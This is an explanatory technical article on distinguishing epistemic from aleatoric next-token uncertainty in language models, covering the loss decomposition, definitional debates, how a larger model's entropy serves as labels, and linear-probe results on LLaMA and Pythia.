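# Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in language models with linear probes

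## What do epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty mean when a model predicts the next token?

A language model predicts what comes next in a text, one token at a time. Tokens are pieces of text such as common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, usually tens of thousands. Given the preceding text, called the context, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities sum to one and make up the next-token distribution. To generate text, software draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the context and runs the model again.

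A language model often puts nearly all the probability on one next token. When it spreads the probability over many tokens, there are two possible reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more data or a better model could remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty remains because the text itself could continue in several ways. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) asked whether a very simple classifier can use a model's internal state to identify which kind of uncertainty caused a given spread. For text, the meanings of the two terms are less settled than these short definitions suggest.

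### Two prompts about a lake

Ahdritz and colleagues introduce the distinction with two prompts. "Vänern is the largest lake in ___" has almost only one right continuation, "Sweden", though "the European Union" would also be true. A model that spreads its probability over several countries here lacks a fact. "Vänern is ___" has many natural continuations, such as "a", "the", "located" and "Sweden's". A model with perfect knowledge of geography and English would still spread its probability over them, because writers continue the sentence in different ways.

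The difference matters for catching false statements in a model's output. One simple approach is to highlight every token to which the model gave a low probability. In an April 2024 blog post on the same work, Ahdritz and colleagues show a problem with this. Suppose a model writes that Vänern is the largest lake in Finland, with a probability of 5% on "Finland". Highlighting that token gives the reader a useful warning. But suppose the model writes "Sweden has beautiful lakes", with 5% on "lakes". The other 95% may be on words like "landscapes", "cities" and "people", which cast no doubt on whether Sweden's lakes are beautiful, yet "lakes" would be highlighted too. Suppressing all uncertainty would also be undesirable. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) points out that aleatoric uncertainty allows a model to be creative, while researchers associate epistemic uncertainty with factual errors.

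The usual measure of spread is predictive entropy. For a next-token distribution q it is

H(q) = −Σ q(t) log₂ q(t),

where the sum runs over all tokens t and the result is in bits. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, 1 bit when two tokens share it equally, 2 bits when four do. It depends only on the size of the probabilities, so it cannot register why they are spread out. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, have a neat illustration. Ask someone whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails, and then whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili will answer fifty-fifty both times, with an entropy of 1 bit both times, and yet a dictionary removes all the uncertainty about the word and none about the coin.

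### Splitting the loss

A short piece of algebra makes the distinction exact. Fix one context. Let p be the true next-token distribution, meaning the frequencies with which each token would follow this context in an endless supply of text of the same sort, and let q be the model's distribution. Training penalises the model by −log₂ q(t) whenever t turns out to be the next token. The average penalty is the cross-entropy:

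CE(p, q) = −Σ p(t) log₂ q(t).

Subtract Σ p(t) log₂ p(t) and add it back, and the expression falls into two parts:

CE(p, q) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t) + Σ p(t) log₂ [p(t) / q(t)] = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

The aleatoric part is H(p), the entropy of the true distribution. It does not contain q, so no improvement to the model can lower it. The epistemic part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution p to the model's distribution q, which measures how much the model loses by not having the true distribution. It is never negative and reaches zero only when q equals p. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) averages both terms over all contexts and calls them the irreducible and the reducible loss.

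Take a model that gives four tokens a probability of 1/4 each. Its predictive entropy is 2 bits. What those 2 bits consist of depends entirely on the truth:

| What really follows the context | Cross-entropy | Aleatoric part, H(p) | Epistemic part, KL(p‖q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same one of the four tokens | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Either of two of them, equally often | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
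| Any of the four, equally often | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |

The model's output is identical in every row, so any quantity computed from these four probabilities alone, such as entropy, is the same for a model that is missing a fact as for a model whose probabilities are exactly right. Much real text is probably like the middle row, with some of both kinds of uncertainty at a single token.

In this example the cross-entropy equals the model's own entropy because an even spread gives the same loss whichever of the four tokens follows, but the two need not be equal in general. If the model puts 97% on one token and 1% on each of the other three, and one of the 1% tokens always follows, the predictive entropy is only about 0.24 bits, while the epistemic part is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Such confident errors are epistemic, but a search among high-entropy tokens will not find them. Ahdritz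 and colleagues concentrate on high-entropy tokens, so their classifier is meant to distinguish the kinds of uncertainty there, not to detect confident mistakes.

### Why calibration does not settle the matter

Before language models are fine-tuned into chat assistants, their probabilities tend to match frequencies. For example, among the multiple-choice questions on which a model puts 30% on answer A, A is right about 30% of the time. A model with this property is called calibrated, but its uncertainty isn't necessarily irreducible.

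A model can be perfectly calibrated and still almost useless. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues describe a model that ignores the context and always predicts the overall frequencies of tokens. If "the" makes up 5% of all text, this model gives "the" a probability of 5% everywhere, including after "Vänern is the largest lake in". It is calibrated because, over the whole corpus, each token appears exactly as often as the model predicts. Ahdritz and colleagues make the same point with a guesser that gives equal probability to every option in a balanced multiple-choice test.

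For calibrated models the missing knowledge has an exact expression. Write X for the context, Y for the next token and q_X for the model's prediction in context X. Calibration makes the average cross-entropy equal to the average predictive entropy, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues then obtain

average H(q_X) = H(Y | X) + I(Y ; X | q_X).

The left side is the model's average uncertainty. H(Y | X) is the average entropy of the true next-token distribution, the aleatoric part. The last term is a conditional mutual information, the number of bits the context reveals about the next token beyond what the model's prediction already reveals. It is zero when the model has extracted everything the context reveals about the next token.

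Two invented corpora illustrate the formula. In one, token A always follows half of the contexts and token B always follows the other half. In the other, a fresh coin toss picks A or B every time. The frequency model gives A and B equal probability throughout, so its predictions have 1 bit of entropy, and it is calibrated on both corpora. That bit is entirely epistemic on the first corpus, because the context determines the next token, and entirely aleatoric on the coin-toss corpus.

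Actual models nearly meet the condition. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues recalibrated 45 model checkpoints from the Pythia, DataDecide, Qwen and Delphi families, log loss on held-out text improved by less than 0.34%. So it is reasonable to read the average entropy of such models as the sum of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. But the identity holds for averages over a corpus and can't be used to divide the uncertainty at a particular token, which is what Ahdritz and colleagues try to do.

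### Where a probe looks

The computation that produces the output probabilities might reveal whether uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric, even if the probabilities themselves do not. A language model processes text in layers, and in each layer it computes a vector for every token, called the token's embedding in that layer (many papers call it a hidden state). The last layer's embedding determines the next-token distribution. Two contexts can have very different embeddings but the same next-token entropy, so an embedding may contain information that the entropy does not.

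To find out, researchers train a linear probe. They keep the model's weights fixed, run text through it and record the embeddings. Then they fit a weight for each number in the embedding so that the weighted sum is high for tokens of one type and low for tokens of the other. The probe has no hidden layer, so if it succeeds, the embedding already contained the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Ahdritz and colleagues derive the training labels from a larger model's confidence.

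They score their probes mainly by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose the probe gives two epistemic tokens (the positive cases) scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two aleatoric tokens 0.6 and 0.2. It ranks three of the four epistemic-aleatoric pairs correctly, missing only 0.4 against 0.6, so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

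It is not obvious that a probe can detect epistemic uncertainty, because this uncertainty is the gap between the model's prediction and the truth, and the gap exists only because the model does not store the truth. But an embedding could plausibly encode that the context requires one specific answer. A reader who has never heard of Vänern can still see that "the largest lake in ___" must be followed by the name of a place, whereas "Vänern is ___" could continue in almost any way.

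### What counts as reducible

The algebra is correct, but it takes the true distribution p as given, and p depends on what one holds fixed. In their 2021 survey in *Machine Learning*, which organises much of the field's vocabulary, Hüllermeier and Waegeman trace a prediction's uncertainty to three sources. Outcomes may vary even for an ideal predictor, the best model of the chosen type may fall short of that ideal, and the trained model may fall short of the best of its type because it has seen too little data. They count the first source as aleatoric and the other two as epistemic, because one can in principle reduce them.

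Hüllermeier and Waegeman then ask what "reducible" means. They conclude that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are relative to a setting, which consists of the inputs, the outputs, the class of models and the probability distribution. For example, two classes of points may overlap when only one feature is measured. No amount of data will separate them in the region of overlap, so the uncertainty there is aleatoric. If measuring a second feature separates the same points, the aleatoric uncertainty disappears, but the epistemic uncertainty increases because a model with more features needs more data to fit. Hüllermeier and Waegeman cite Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, two engineers who reached the same view in 2009.

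For a language model, the features are the context. If a long article on Swedish geography precedes "Vänern is ___", fewer continuations are plausible. On average, more context can only lower the entropy of the true next-token distribution. The literature does not treat this effect consistently. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with the toss of a fair coin, which no added context can make more predictable, and lists worked examples in the prompt among the ways to reduce epistemic uncertainty. Under the cross-entropy split, however, a longer prompt creates a new prediction problem with its own p, so the improvement may come from a reduction in either the aleatoric or the epistemic part.

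Researchers disagree more sharply about error that comes from the choice of model class. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a straight line fitted to data that follow a curve. Some error remains however much data one collects. One school calls this error aleatoric because no straight line can do better, while another calls it epistemic because a curve could. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) likewise notes that a richer model can resolve what a simpler one treats as noise. Ahdritz and colleagues take the second view and define aleatoric uncertainty as whatever remains in the limit of infinitely large models and infinite data. A small model's uncertainty about something it could never fit into its weights therefore counts as epistemic. This definition is sensible for language models because their loss keeps falling as they grow, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues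 loosely identify the part of the loss that depends on size with limited capacity. Hüllermeier and Waegeman had thought that one could safely neglect the limits of the model class for neural networks because these networks are so flexible.

Defining epistemic uncertainty as the part that would vanish with infinite data leaves open where the data come from. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example that shows why this matters. Inputs come from two regions, 0 and 1, but all the training data come from region 0, where every label is a fair coin toss. In region 1, a single hidden bit determines the label. The label in region 1 therefore has one bit of uncertainty, and all of it is epistemic by the field's standard measure, the mutual information between the hidden bit and the label, because anyone who knew the bit would know the label. One example from region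 1 would remove this uncertainty, but no amount of data from region 0 would reduce it. So no classification can both use that measure and define epistemic uncertainty as the part that vanishes with more training data. Young instead proposes three kinds of uncertainty, which are aleatoric, epistemic that more of the same data can reduce, and epistemic that only data from a different source can reduce.

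Similar cases are common in text. A model can't learn a fact from a larger web crawl if nobody has put that fact on the web. Rare facts are nearly as hard to learn. If a small share η of the training data comes from region 1, more data does reduce the uncertainty, but Young shows that n examples reduce it by essentially nothing unless η is at least on the order of 1/n. Uncertainty about a fact that appears in one document in a billion is therefore reducible in principle, but not in practice for a model that reads a million documents.

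Others would drop the two-way division altogether. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, find that researchers use "aleatoric" for at least four different quantities, including the entropy of the training data, the entropy of the evaluation data and the entropy that a model's predictions would have after unlimited training. They argue that the split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is well defined only after one specifies a loss function, a learning method and a policy for gathering data. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the dichotomy too crude for language models, and *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023), written from a statistician's viewpoint, holds that sources of uncertainty do not always fall into the two classes. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) uses the terms in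 nearly the reverse of their sense here. Its instructions to an automated judge label a wrong answer "epistemic" if the reasoning is assertive and "aleatoric" if it hedges or admits ignorance, so a model that writes that it does not know which country Vänern is in would exhibit aleatoric uncertainty.

Kirchhof and colleagues add an objection specific to chatbots. If a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country, several dates are correct given only that question, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. But the chatbot can reduce it by asking which country the user means. They cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, contain ambiguities of this kind. They also report that on images, across a wide range of methods, estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty rise and fall almost together, with rank correlations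 between 0.8 and 0.999, which suggests that many existing tools do not separate them much. They would still keep the terms, including for the training of language models, provided that researchers state what they mean by them and what they want the estimate for.

I think these criticisms apply only in part to next-token prediction, because the setting already fixes most of what the critics want fixed. The context is only the preceding text, the outcomes are the tokens of the vocabulary, and the loss is log loss, for which Bickford Smith and colleagues show that entropy is the matching measure of uncertainty. The chatbot's clarifying question lengthens the context, so it belongs to a later prediction. Young's objection still applies, since "more data" has to mean data from somewhere. One also still has to choose which body of text defines the truth, because "Vänern is ___" continues differently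 in an encyclopedia and in a holiday diary. Once that choice is made, H(p) and KL(p‖q) are definite numbers at every token. They are hard to measure, however, because a context of a few dozen words has usually occurred only once in everything ever written, so nobody can find p by counting what came next.

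## How can a larger model stand in for the unknown true distribution?

Ahdritz and colleagues use a stronger language model in place of the true distribution p. They run a smaller and a larger model on the same text, such as the 2023 models LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 65B, which have about 7 billion and 65 billion weights. Wherever the smaller model is unsure of the next token, they check how sure the larger model is. If the larger model is nearly certain, the token was predictable and the smaller model lacked some knowledge, so they label the token epistemic-like. If the larger model is about as unsure as the smaller one, they label it aleatoric-like. They add "-like" because the larger model only approximates the true distribution.

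A larger model is a reasonable stand-in for p because cross-entropy splits into H(p) and a KL term, and only the KL term depends on the model. If the larger model has lower loss on some body of text, its predictions are therefore closer to p on average. Loss keeps falling as models grow, so we can expect this to hold for almost any larger model in the same family. If the larger model matched p exactly, its entropy would be H(p), the aleatoric uncertainty. However, the argument holds only for averages, while the labels are for single tokens, and the smaller model may be closer to p on some of them.

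### From raw text to labelled tokens

The procedure starts from text that neither model saw in training, to rule out memorisation. For the LLaMA models, Ahdritz and colleagues collected 71,586 Wikipedia articles, about 18.5 million tokens, created between the end of the models' training data and June 2023. They chose articles by creation date rather than last edit, because an old article with a recent correction is still mostly text that the models have seen. They also used held-out parts of the Pile, a large public collection of prose and code. If the larger model had seen the text, it might be certain of a token only because it had memorised the passage, and nobody could predict that certainty from the smaller model's embeddings without knowing what was in the larger model's training data.

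Both models then process each text as written, and the researchers compute the entropy of each model's next-token distribution at every position. The label depends only on these two entropies, not on the token that actually comes next.

Next they keep only the tokens on which the smaller model's entropy is within a set band, by default 2 to 3 bits. The lower limit removes tokens on which the smaller model has little uncertainty to explain. The upper limit keeps the band narrow, which stops a probe from predicting the larger model's entropy from the smaller model's alone. That would work quite well over all tokens, because the two entropies rise and fall together. Within a one-bit band the correlation is negligible, so a probe that succeeds there must be using other information.

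Inside the band, a token is epistemic-like if the larger model's entropy is below 0.2 bits, and aleatoric-like if it is within 0.1 bits of the smaller model's entropy at the same token. All other tokens drop out. The first condition is strict, because a distribution with less than 0.2 bits of entropy has to put about 97% or more on a single token. Some invented values show how the rules work:

| Smaller model's entropy | Larger model's entropy | Outcome |
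|---|---|---|
| 2.4 bits | 0.1 bits | Epistemic-like |
| 2.4 bits | 2.45 bits | Aleatoric-like |
| 2.4 bits | 1.2 bits | Dropped: the larger model is only partly sure |
| 2.4 bits | 2.8 bits | Dropped: the larger model is the less sure of the two |
| 4.1 bits | 0.1 bits | Dropped: outside the band |

The gap between the two classes excludes tokens whose label would flip with a slight change in the larger model's entropy. It also makes the task easier, and Ahdritz and colleagues present this version as a proof of concept. In a second version, they remove the gap and split all tokens in the band at a fixed value of the larger model's entropy, usually 1 bit.

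The last step balances the two labels for each preceding token. Almost any model is unsure of the next word after a full stop, so a probe could score well by learning which preceding tokens usually go with which label. To prevent this, the researchers take each preceding token separately and randomly discard cases from the more common class until the classes are about equal. If a comma comes before 100 epistemic-like tokens and 400 aleatoric-like ones, they discard each of the 400 with probability 1 − 100/400, or 75%, which leaves about 100. If a preceding token occurs with only one label, they discard all its cases. Afterwards the preceding token alone carries practically no information about the label. Combinations of two or more words still might, which is one reason for testing the probes on other kinds of text.

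The selected tokens are a small and unusual sample of the text. Even within the band, the larger model's entropy is mostly close to the smaller model's and seldom near zero, so the equal class sizes do not reflect how often each kind of token occurs. The selection also depends on both models, so the Pythia pair (1.4B and 12B) has a different set of tokens from the LLaMA pairs, and results for different pairs are not strictly comparable.

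### When both models lack the fact

If neither model has the relevant knowledge, both are uncertain, and the method labels the token aleatoric-like even though its uncertainty is epistemic. Ahdritz and colleagues call this the most important limitation of their approach.

One of their examples is an article on Al Mudhafr Al-Asfal, a sub-district in Yemen. The prompt ends with "had a population of 3527", and LLaMA 30B's next-token prediction is uncertain. LLaMA splits numbers into single digits, so the next token could be a fifth digit, a full stop, or the start of a phrase like "according to the 2004 census", which is how an article on another Yemeni sub-district in the same dataset continues. Anyone who knew the recorded population would know that the number is complete, but whether to cite the census there is up to the writer. The uncertainty is therefore probably partly epistemic and partly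 aleatoric, but all of it counts as aleatoric.

The paper also gives a clearer example. The prompt contains the name Anastas Ngjela and a date of birth, 3 March 1934, and ends after the first digit of what is presumably the date of death. There is hardly any choice of wording at that point, and somebody who knew the date could name the next token, but LLaMA 30B is unsure, so the label is again aleatoric-like. The examples come from a list of cases where the labels disagreed with another method, which tests whether a model copies a hint. Ahdritz and colleagues note that such disagreement often occurs where the larger model itself lacks knowledge.

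This kind of error is hard to avoid because the paired models come from the same family and share their training data, so a fact missing from the data is missing from both. The labels can detect only ignorance that a larger model trained on the same sort of text would not have. In Young's terms, they miss the epistemic uncertainty that only data from a different source can reduce.

### When the larger model is too sure

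Memorisation causes the opposite error, making aleatoric uncertainty look epistemic. If the larger model has memorised a passage word for word, it will predict the next token with certainty even where the writer could have continued in many ways. The method then labels every such token on which the smaller model is uncertain as epistemic-like. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a memorised aleatoric passage from real epistemic uncertainty. Using new Wikipedia articles reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, because a new article can quote or copy old text.

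In an example from their blog post, Ahdritz and colleagues ran LLaMA 7B and 30B on a Wikipedia passage about the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and marked the tokens on which the entropies differed most. One is the first name of his doctoral supervisor, Max Born, for which the smaller model's leading guesses were "Max", "Arnold" and "Albert". Here the smaller model lacked a fact. But several other tokens belong to a remark that an examiner reportedly made after Oppenheimer's oral exam, "He was on the point of questioning me." A reader could not work out this wording from knowledge of physics or history. Ahdritz and colleagues note that the larger model seems to have learned the quotation.

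Whether such a label is wrong depends on which distribution we take as the truth. If many documents repeat the remark, these words are nearly always followed by the rest of it in real text, so H(p) is close to zero and the smaller model lacks something it could learn. If the larger model has memorized a sentence from one private diary, the label is the same, but the larger model's certainty reflects an accident of its training data, and another writer in the same position would have continued differently.

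The larger model can also be confident and wrong, and the procedure can't detect this because it ignores the actual next token. If the larger model confidently places Lake Vänern in Finland instead of Sweden, the label "epistemic-like" is still correct, though by luck, because the question has a single answer and the smaller model was uncertain because it lacked that answer. But if the larger model is confident in one continuation where writers really vary, the label is wrong.

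Calibration limits these mistakes to roughly 3% of the tokens that the larger model predicts with 97% probability. But that rate is an average over all such tokens, and the procedure selects those on which the smaller model is unsure. These are likely to be harder than average, so the larger model may well be wrong about them more often.

### Mixtures, and equal entropies on different tokens

Many tokens involve both kinds of uncertainty. For example, a smaller model might spread its probability evenly over four tokens when only two of them can follow. A perfect proxy would have 1 bit of entropy against the smaller model's 2 bits, and the token would be left out of the labelled data because of this gap. These data therefore contain few of the mixtures that a good proxy could reveal. Most of those that remain are in the aleatoric-like class, which Ahdritz and colleagues describe as a catch-all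 for purely aleatoric tokens, tokens on which both models have some of each kind of uncertainty, and tokens on which both lack a fact. The epistemic-like class should be purer, since it includes a token only if the larger model is certain.

Labels for single tokens also miss uncertainty about what a whole sentence will claim. A model that has not learned where Vänern is may still write "Vänern is located in" and show uncertainty only at the next word. Ahdritz and colleagues set this kind of uncertainty aside, arguing that one can often find a particular token that determines the model's answer.

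A further error would occur even with a perfect proxy. Two distributions with the same entropy can favour entirely different tokens. Imagine the context "Most skiers visit the Chilean resort in ___". The smaller model treats Chile as if it were in the northern hemisphere, while the larger model has the seasons right:

| | December, January, February, March | June, July, August, September | Entropy |
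|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 24% each | 1% each | 2.24 bits |
| Larger model | 1% each | 24% each | 2.24 bits |

The smaller model's entropy is in the band and the larger model's is identical, so the token is aleatoric-like. Now let the larger model's distribution be the true one. The aleatoric part of the smaller model's loss is 2.24 bits. The epistemic part is

KL(p‖q) = 4 × 0.24 × log₂(0.24/0.01) + 4 × 0.01 × log₂(0.01/0.24) ≈ 4.22 bits.

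About two-thirds of the smaller model's 6.46-bit loss comes from its lack of information about when winter occurs in Chile, and the label reflects none of it. Predictions from two models in the same family will rarely differ this completely, but the label can fail to reflect smaller differences in the same way.

Epistemic-like labels are therefore more trustworthy in principle than aleatoric-like ones, which could be wrong even if the larger model were perfect. With a perfect larger model, an epistemic-like label would always be right, because near-zero entropy in the true distribution means there is almost no aleatoric uncertainty.

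### Targets other than entropy

One could remove this last error by comparing the distributions themselves. Ahdritz and colleagues write that the most detailed version of their task would be to predict the difference between the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. They instead predicted one summary number at a time and tried four different ones. Two are the larger model's entropy and the logarithm of that entropy, which spreads out the values near zero (on a logarithmic scale, 0.02 bits is as far from 0.2 as 0.2 is from 2). The other two are the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the models and its logarithm.

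The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far two distributions q and r lie from their average m = ½(q + r):

JSD(q, r) = ½ KL(q‖m) + ½ KL(r‖m).

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 bit when they have no token in common. In the Chilean skiing example, the average of the two distributions gives each of the eight months 12.5%, and the divergence is 0.76 bits. In a typical epistemic-like case, where the smaller model divides its probability equally among four tokens and the larger model is certain of one of them, the divergence is only 0.55 bits. By this measure, the models disagree more in the skiing example, even though the entropy rule classifies it as aleatoric-like.

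Ahdritz and colleagues stayed with entropy because it was the simplest target and they did not need another to reach high accuracy. But a probe can accurately predict the larger model's entropy even if entropy is not the best sign of missing knowledge, so high accuracy can't show that the target was well chosen.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use a target closer to the definition of epistemic uncertainty. They estimate the reducible loss in each context as the KL divergence from a fixed reference model to the model under study, using the reference in place of p. Their reference is Qwen2.5-72B for the Qwen models and MPT-30B for Pythia. In the skiing example, this would yield the full 4.22 bits. The target is also a number rather than a yes-or-no label, so mixtures need not be discarded. But if neither model has learned a fact and both make the same predictions, the KL divergence is zero, as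 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so neither measure detects the missing knowledge.

### Would a still larger model help?

Ahdritz and colleagues suggest in their blog post that simply scaling up the larger model can deal with the missed epistemic tokens. They are more cautious in the paper's appendix, where they give reasons why this could make the probe's task either easier or harder.

The probe's task could become easier with a more capable large model, which would have less epistemic uncertainty of its own. Fewer knowable facts would be labeled aleatoric-like, so the probe would have fewer contradictory examples to learn from. With a good enough proxy, the date of Anastas Ngjela's death would be labeled epistemic.

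On the other hand, a stronger model finds regularities in text that looks unpredictable to a weaker one. Ahdritz and colleagues mention obscure idioms and archaic verb conjugations, and add that there may be patterns human readers do not notice at all. Such tokens would change from aleatoric-like to epistemic-like. The new labels would be more accurate, but the smaller model's embeddings may contain no sign that these tokens are predictable. A larger model has also usually memorised more text, which adds wrong labels that the smaller model cannot predict.

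A proxy that is too similar to the smaller model creates a different problem. The more similar the two are, the better the smaller model's own entropy predicts the larger model's, and if they were the same model, the prediction would be perfect but useless. This extreme case would be obvious after filtering, because every token in the band would be aleatoric-like and the balancing step would discard them all, since the other class would be empty.

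In the LLaMA experiments, labels from the 30B and 65B models led to similar results. Ahdritz and colleagues suggest that LLaMA 30B may already have enough knowledge to serve as the proxy, but the two opposing effects could also have cancelled out. They wanted to repeat the test with a proxy on the scale of ChatGPT.

### How much ignorance is left in the proxy?

Later work on scaling allows a rough estimate. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the loss of dozens of public models on web pages collected in August 2026, chosen to limit overlap with the models' training data. They report losses in nats per byte of text. A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits. Measuring loss per byte allows comparisons between models with different vocabularies.

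Calculating the reducible part of a loss requires knowing the irreducible part, the average of H(p), which nobody can observe. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues infer it from how loss falls with model size. They fitted curves to 28 groups of models from five families, assuming that all the curves level off at the same floor. The best estimate of this floor is 0.317 nats per byte, but values from 0.260 to 0.334 are also compatible with the data. The fit alone would allow slightly higher values, but they capped the range at the lowest loss any model had reached, since the irreducible loss cannot be higher than that. They treat the range as a sensitivity test, not a proper confidence interval.

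Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024 that is far stronger than the smaller models in these studies, has a loss of 0.395 nats per byte on the same text. The reducible share is

(0.395 − 0.317) / 0.395 ≈ 20%,

or between 16% and 34% across the range of possible floors. A Qwen token covers about 4.8 bytes of this text, so the gap is roughly half a bit per token.

Because these models are close to calibrated, Qwen2.5-72B's average entropy is about the same as its average loss. The labelling scheme in effect counts all of the larger model's entropy as aleatoric, so with Qwen2.5-72B as the proxy, it would overstate the aleatoric uncertainty in this text by about a quarter on average.

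The figure is worse for Pythia 12B, the larger model in the Pythia experiments. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that a simple recalibration reduced its loss by 0.00031 bits per byte, or 0.044%, so its loss was about 0.70 bits (0.49 nats) per byte. Using the same floor, about 35% of that loss is reducible, and treating the model's entropy as the true entropy would overstate the aleatoric part by about half. Some of this excess may come from the test material, because Pythia's training data are years older than the web pages. The gap is probably smaller on text from the Pile. LLaMA 65B, which is similar in size to Qwen2.5-72B but older, probably falls between Qwen2.5-72B and Pythia 12B.

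We can't infer the labels' error rate from these shares. An average of half a bit per token could come from a small shortfall on almost every token, which would change few labels, or from large shortfalls on a minority of tokens such as names, dates and figures. The second pattern would do more harm, because a detector of missing knowledge most needs to get those tokens right. The averages also cover all tokens, not only those in the entropy band.

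A direct check would require prompts whose correct label is known without a proxy. Ahdritz and colleagues tried to build such a set from Wikidata, a public database of facts linked to Wikipedia. They wrote prompts in two directions, such as "Stockholm is located in ___", which has one correct answer, and "Sweden is home to ___", which has many. They kept prompts of the second type only if the database had at least five answers. The attempt failed because the prompts were not varied enough and the models often did not respond to them as intended. One reason was that Wikidata's categories are so broad that it is hard to write a natural sentence that works in both directions.

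## How well does a linear probe on a frozen smaller model predict the larger model's confidence?

Using labels from LLaMA 30B, a linear probe on LLaMA 7B ranks a random epistemic-like token above a random aleatoric-like one about 94% of the time on the filtered and balanced Wikipedia tokens. The same kind of probe does less well on Pythia. The probe takes only an embedding from the smaller model as input, so once trained it adds almost no computation to running that model.

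### The probe and its training

For each selected token, Ahdritz and colleagues take the embedding from which the smaller model is about to predict that token, in one chosen layer. In LLaMA 7B this embedding is a list of 4,096 numbers, h₁ to h₄₀₉₆. The linear probe converts a weighted sum of them into a probability:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆ + b

P(epistemic-like) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

Training has to find only the 4,096 weights and the constant b. Set y = 1 for an epistemic-like token and y = 0 for an aleatoric-like one. The loss on one token is then

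−y ln P − (1 − y) ln(1 − P).

If s = 2, for example, the probe gives the epistemic-like class a probability of 0.88. The loss is then 0.13 if the label is epistemic-like and 2.13 if it isn't. The Adam optimiser adjusts the weights in small steps (the learning rate is 10⁻⁵) to reduce the average loss. Training stops when the loss on a separate validation set stops improving.

Ahdritz and colleagues also trained a nonlinear probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer of 2,048 units and, on LLaMA 7B, more than 8 million weights. It can use combinations of features that no weighted sum can express, so comparing it with the linear probe indicates how much of the usable information is in linear form.

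The training set contains 65,786 of the 71,586 new Wikipedia articles, and the validation and test sets contain 2,900 each. All scores come from test articles. Each probe in the main comparison covers a single entropy band, by default 2 to 3 bits.

### Scores on new Wikipedia articles

The main results are for the easier version of the task, with a gap between the two classes:

| Smaller / larger model | Layer | Linear AUROC | Linear accuracy | Nonlinear AUROC |
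|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B / 30B | 16 of 32 | 0.94 | 86% | 0.94 |
| LLaMA 7B / 30B | last | 0.90 | 83% | 0.92 |
| LLaMA 7B / 65B | 16 of 32 | 0.93 | 85% | 0.93 |
| LLaMA 7B / 65B | last | 0.88 | 80% | 0.92 |
| Pythia 1.4B / 12B | 8 | 0.87 | 79% | 0.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B / 12B | last | 0.86 | 79% | 0.91 |
| Llama 2 7B / 70B | last | 0.90 | 83% | 0.93 |

The best linear Wikipedia probe misclassifies about one token in seven, on a test set that excludes ambiguous cases and where guessing would be right half the time. Ahdritz and colleagues are therefore too generous when they call the Wikipedia probes "almost perfect classifiers" in their blog post. Some of the probe's errors may come from wrong labels, such as those on passages that the larger model has memorised.

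In the published conference paper, Ahdritz and colleagues write that small linear probes reach an AUC above 0.9 "across model pairings and datasets". That claim also needs a qualification, because on Wikipedia the linear Pythia probe reaches only 0.87 in the better of the two layers. The nonlinear probe just about reaches 0.9.

Pythia's lower score could be due to Pythia 1.4B being much smaller than LLaMA 7B, or to Pythia 12B being a weaker stand-in for the truth. But the size of the smaller model can't be the whole explanation, because a linear probe on the same Pythia model reaches 0.92 when Ahdritz and colleagues train and test it on the Pile. That higher score could come from the familiar kind of text, since Pythia was trained on the Pile, or from having roughly nine times as much text for training the probe. The last-layer LLaMA probes also improve on the Pile, from 0.90 to 0.92 with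 the 30B labels and from 0.88 to 0.93 with the 65B labels, which fits either explanation.

The result does not depend much on the choice of entropy band. For Llama 2, the linear probe's AUROC is 0.91 in the 1 to 2 bit band, 0.90 in the default band and 0.87 in the 3 to 4 bit band. On the Pile, the corresponding scores for LLaMA 7B/65B are 0.90, 0.93 and 0.93, so there is no consistent trend across bands. The linear probe also scores 0.90 when the smaller model is the chat version of Llama 2 7B, so chat training does not destroy the signal.

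Testing within Wikipedia has a weakness because many new articles follow a template. The articles on Yemeni sub-districts, for example, have nearly the same wording. If such articles appear in both the training and test sets, a probe can learn that a certain slot in the template is predictable without learning anything more general about missing knowledge. Balancing the preceding tokens does not prevent this.

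### Middle layers and last layers

The choice of layer matters more for LLaMA than for Pythia. Moving a linear probe from LLaMA 7B's last layer to layer 16 raises its AUROC from 0.90 to 0.94 with the 30B labels and from 0.88 to 0.93 with the 65B labels. The linear Pythia probe gains only 0.01, and the nonlinear Pythia probe is slightly better on the last layer.

The Llama 2 score is from the last layer, so the fair comparison is with the last-layer LLaMA scores of 0.90 and 0.88, not with 0.94. Compared this way, Llama 2 is no worse than LLaMA.

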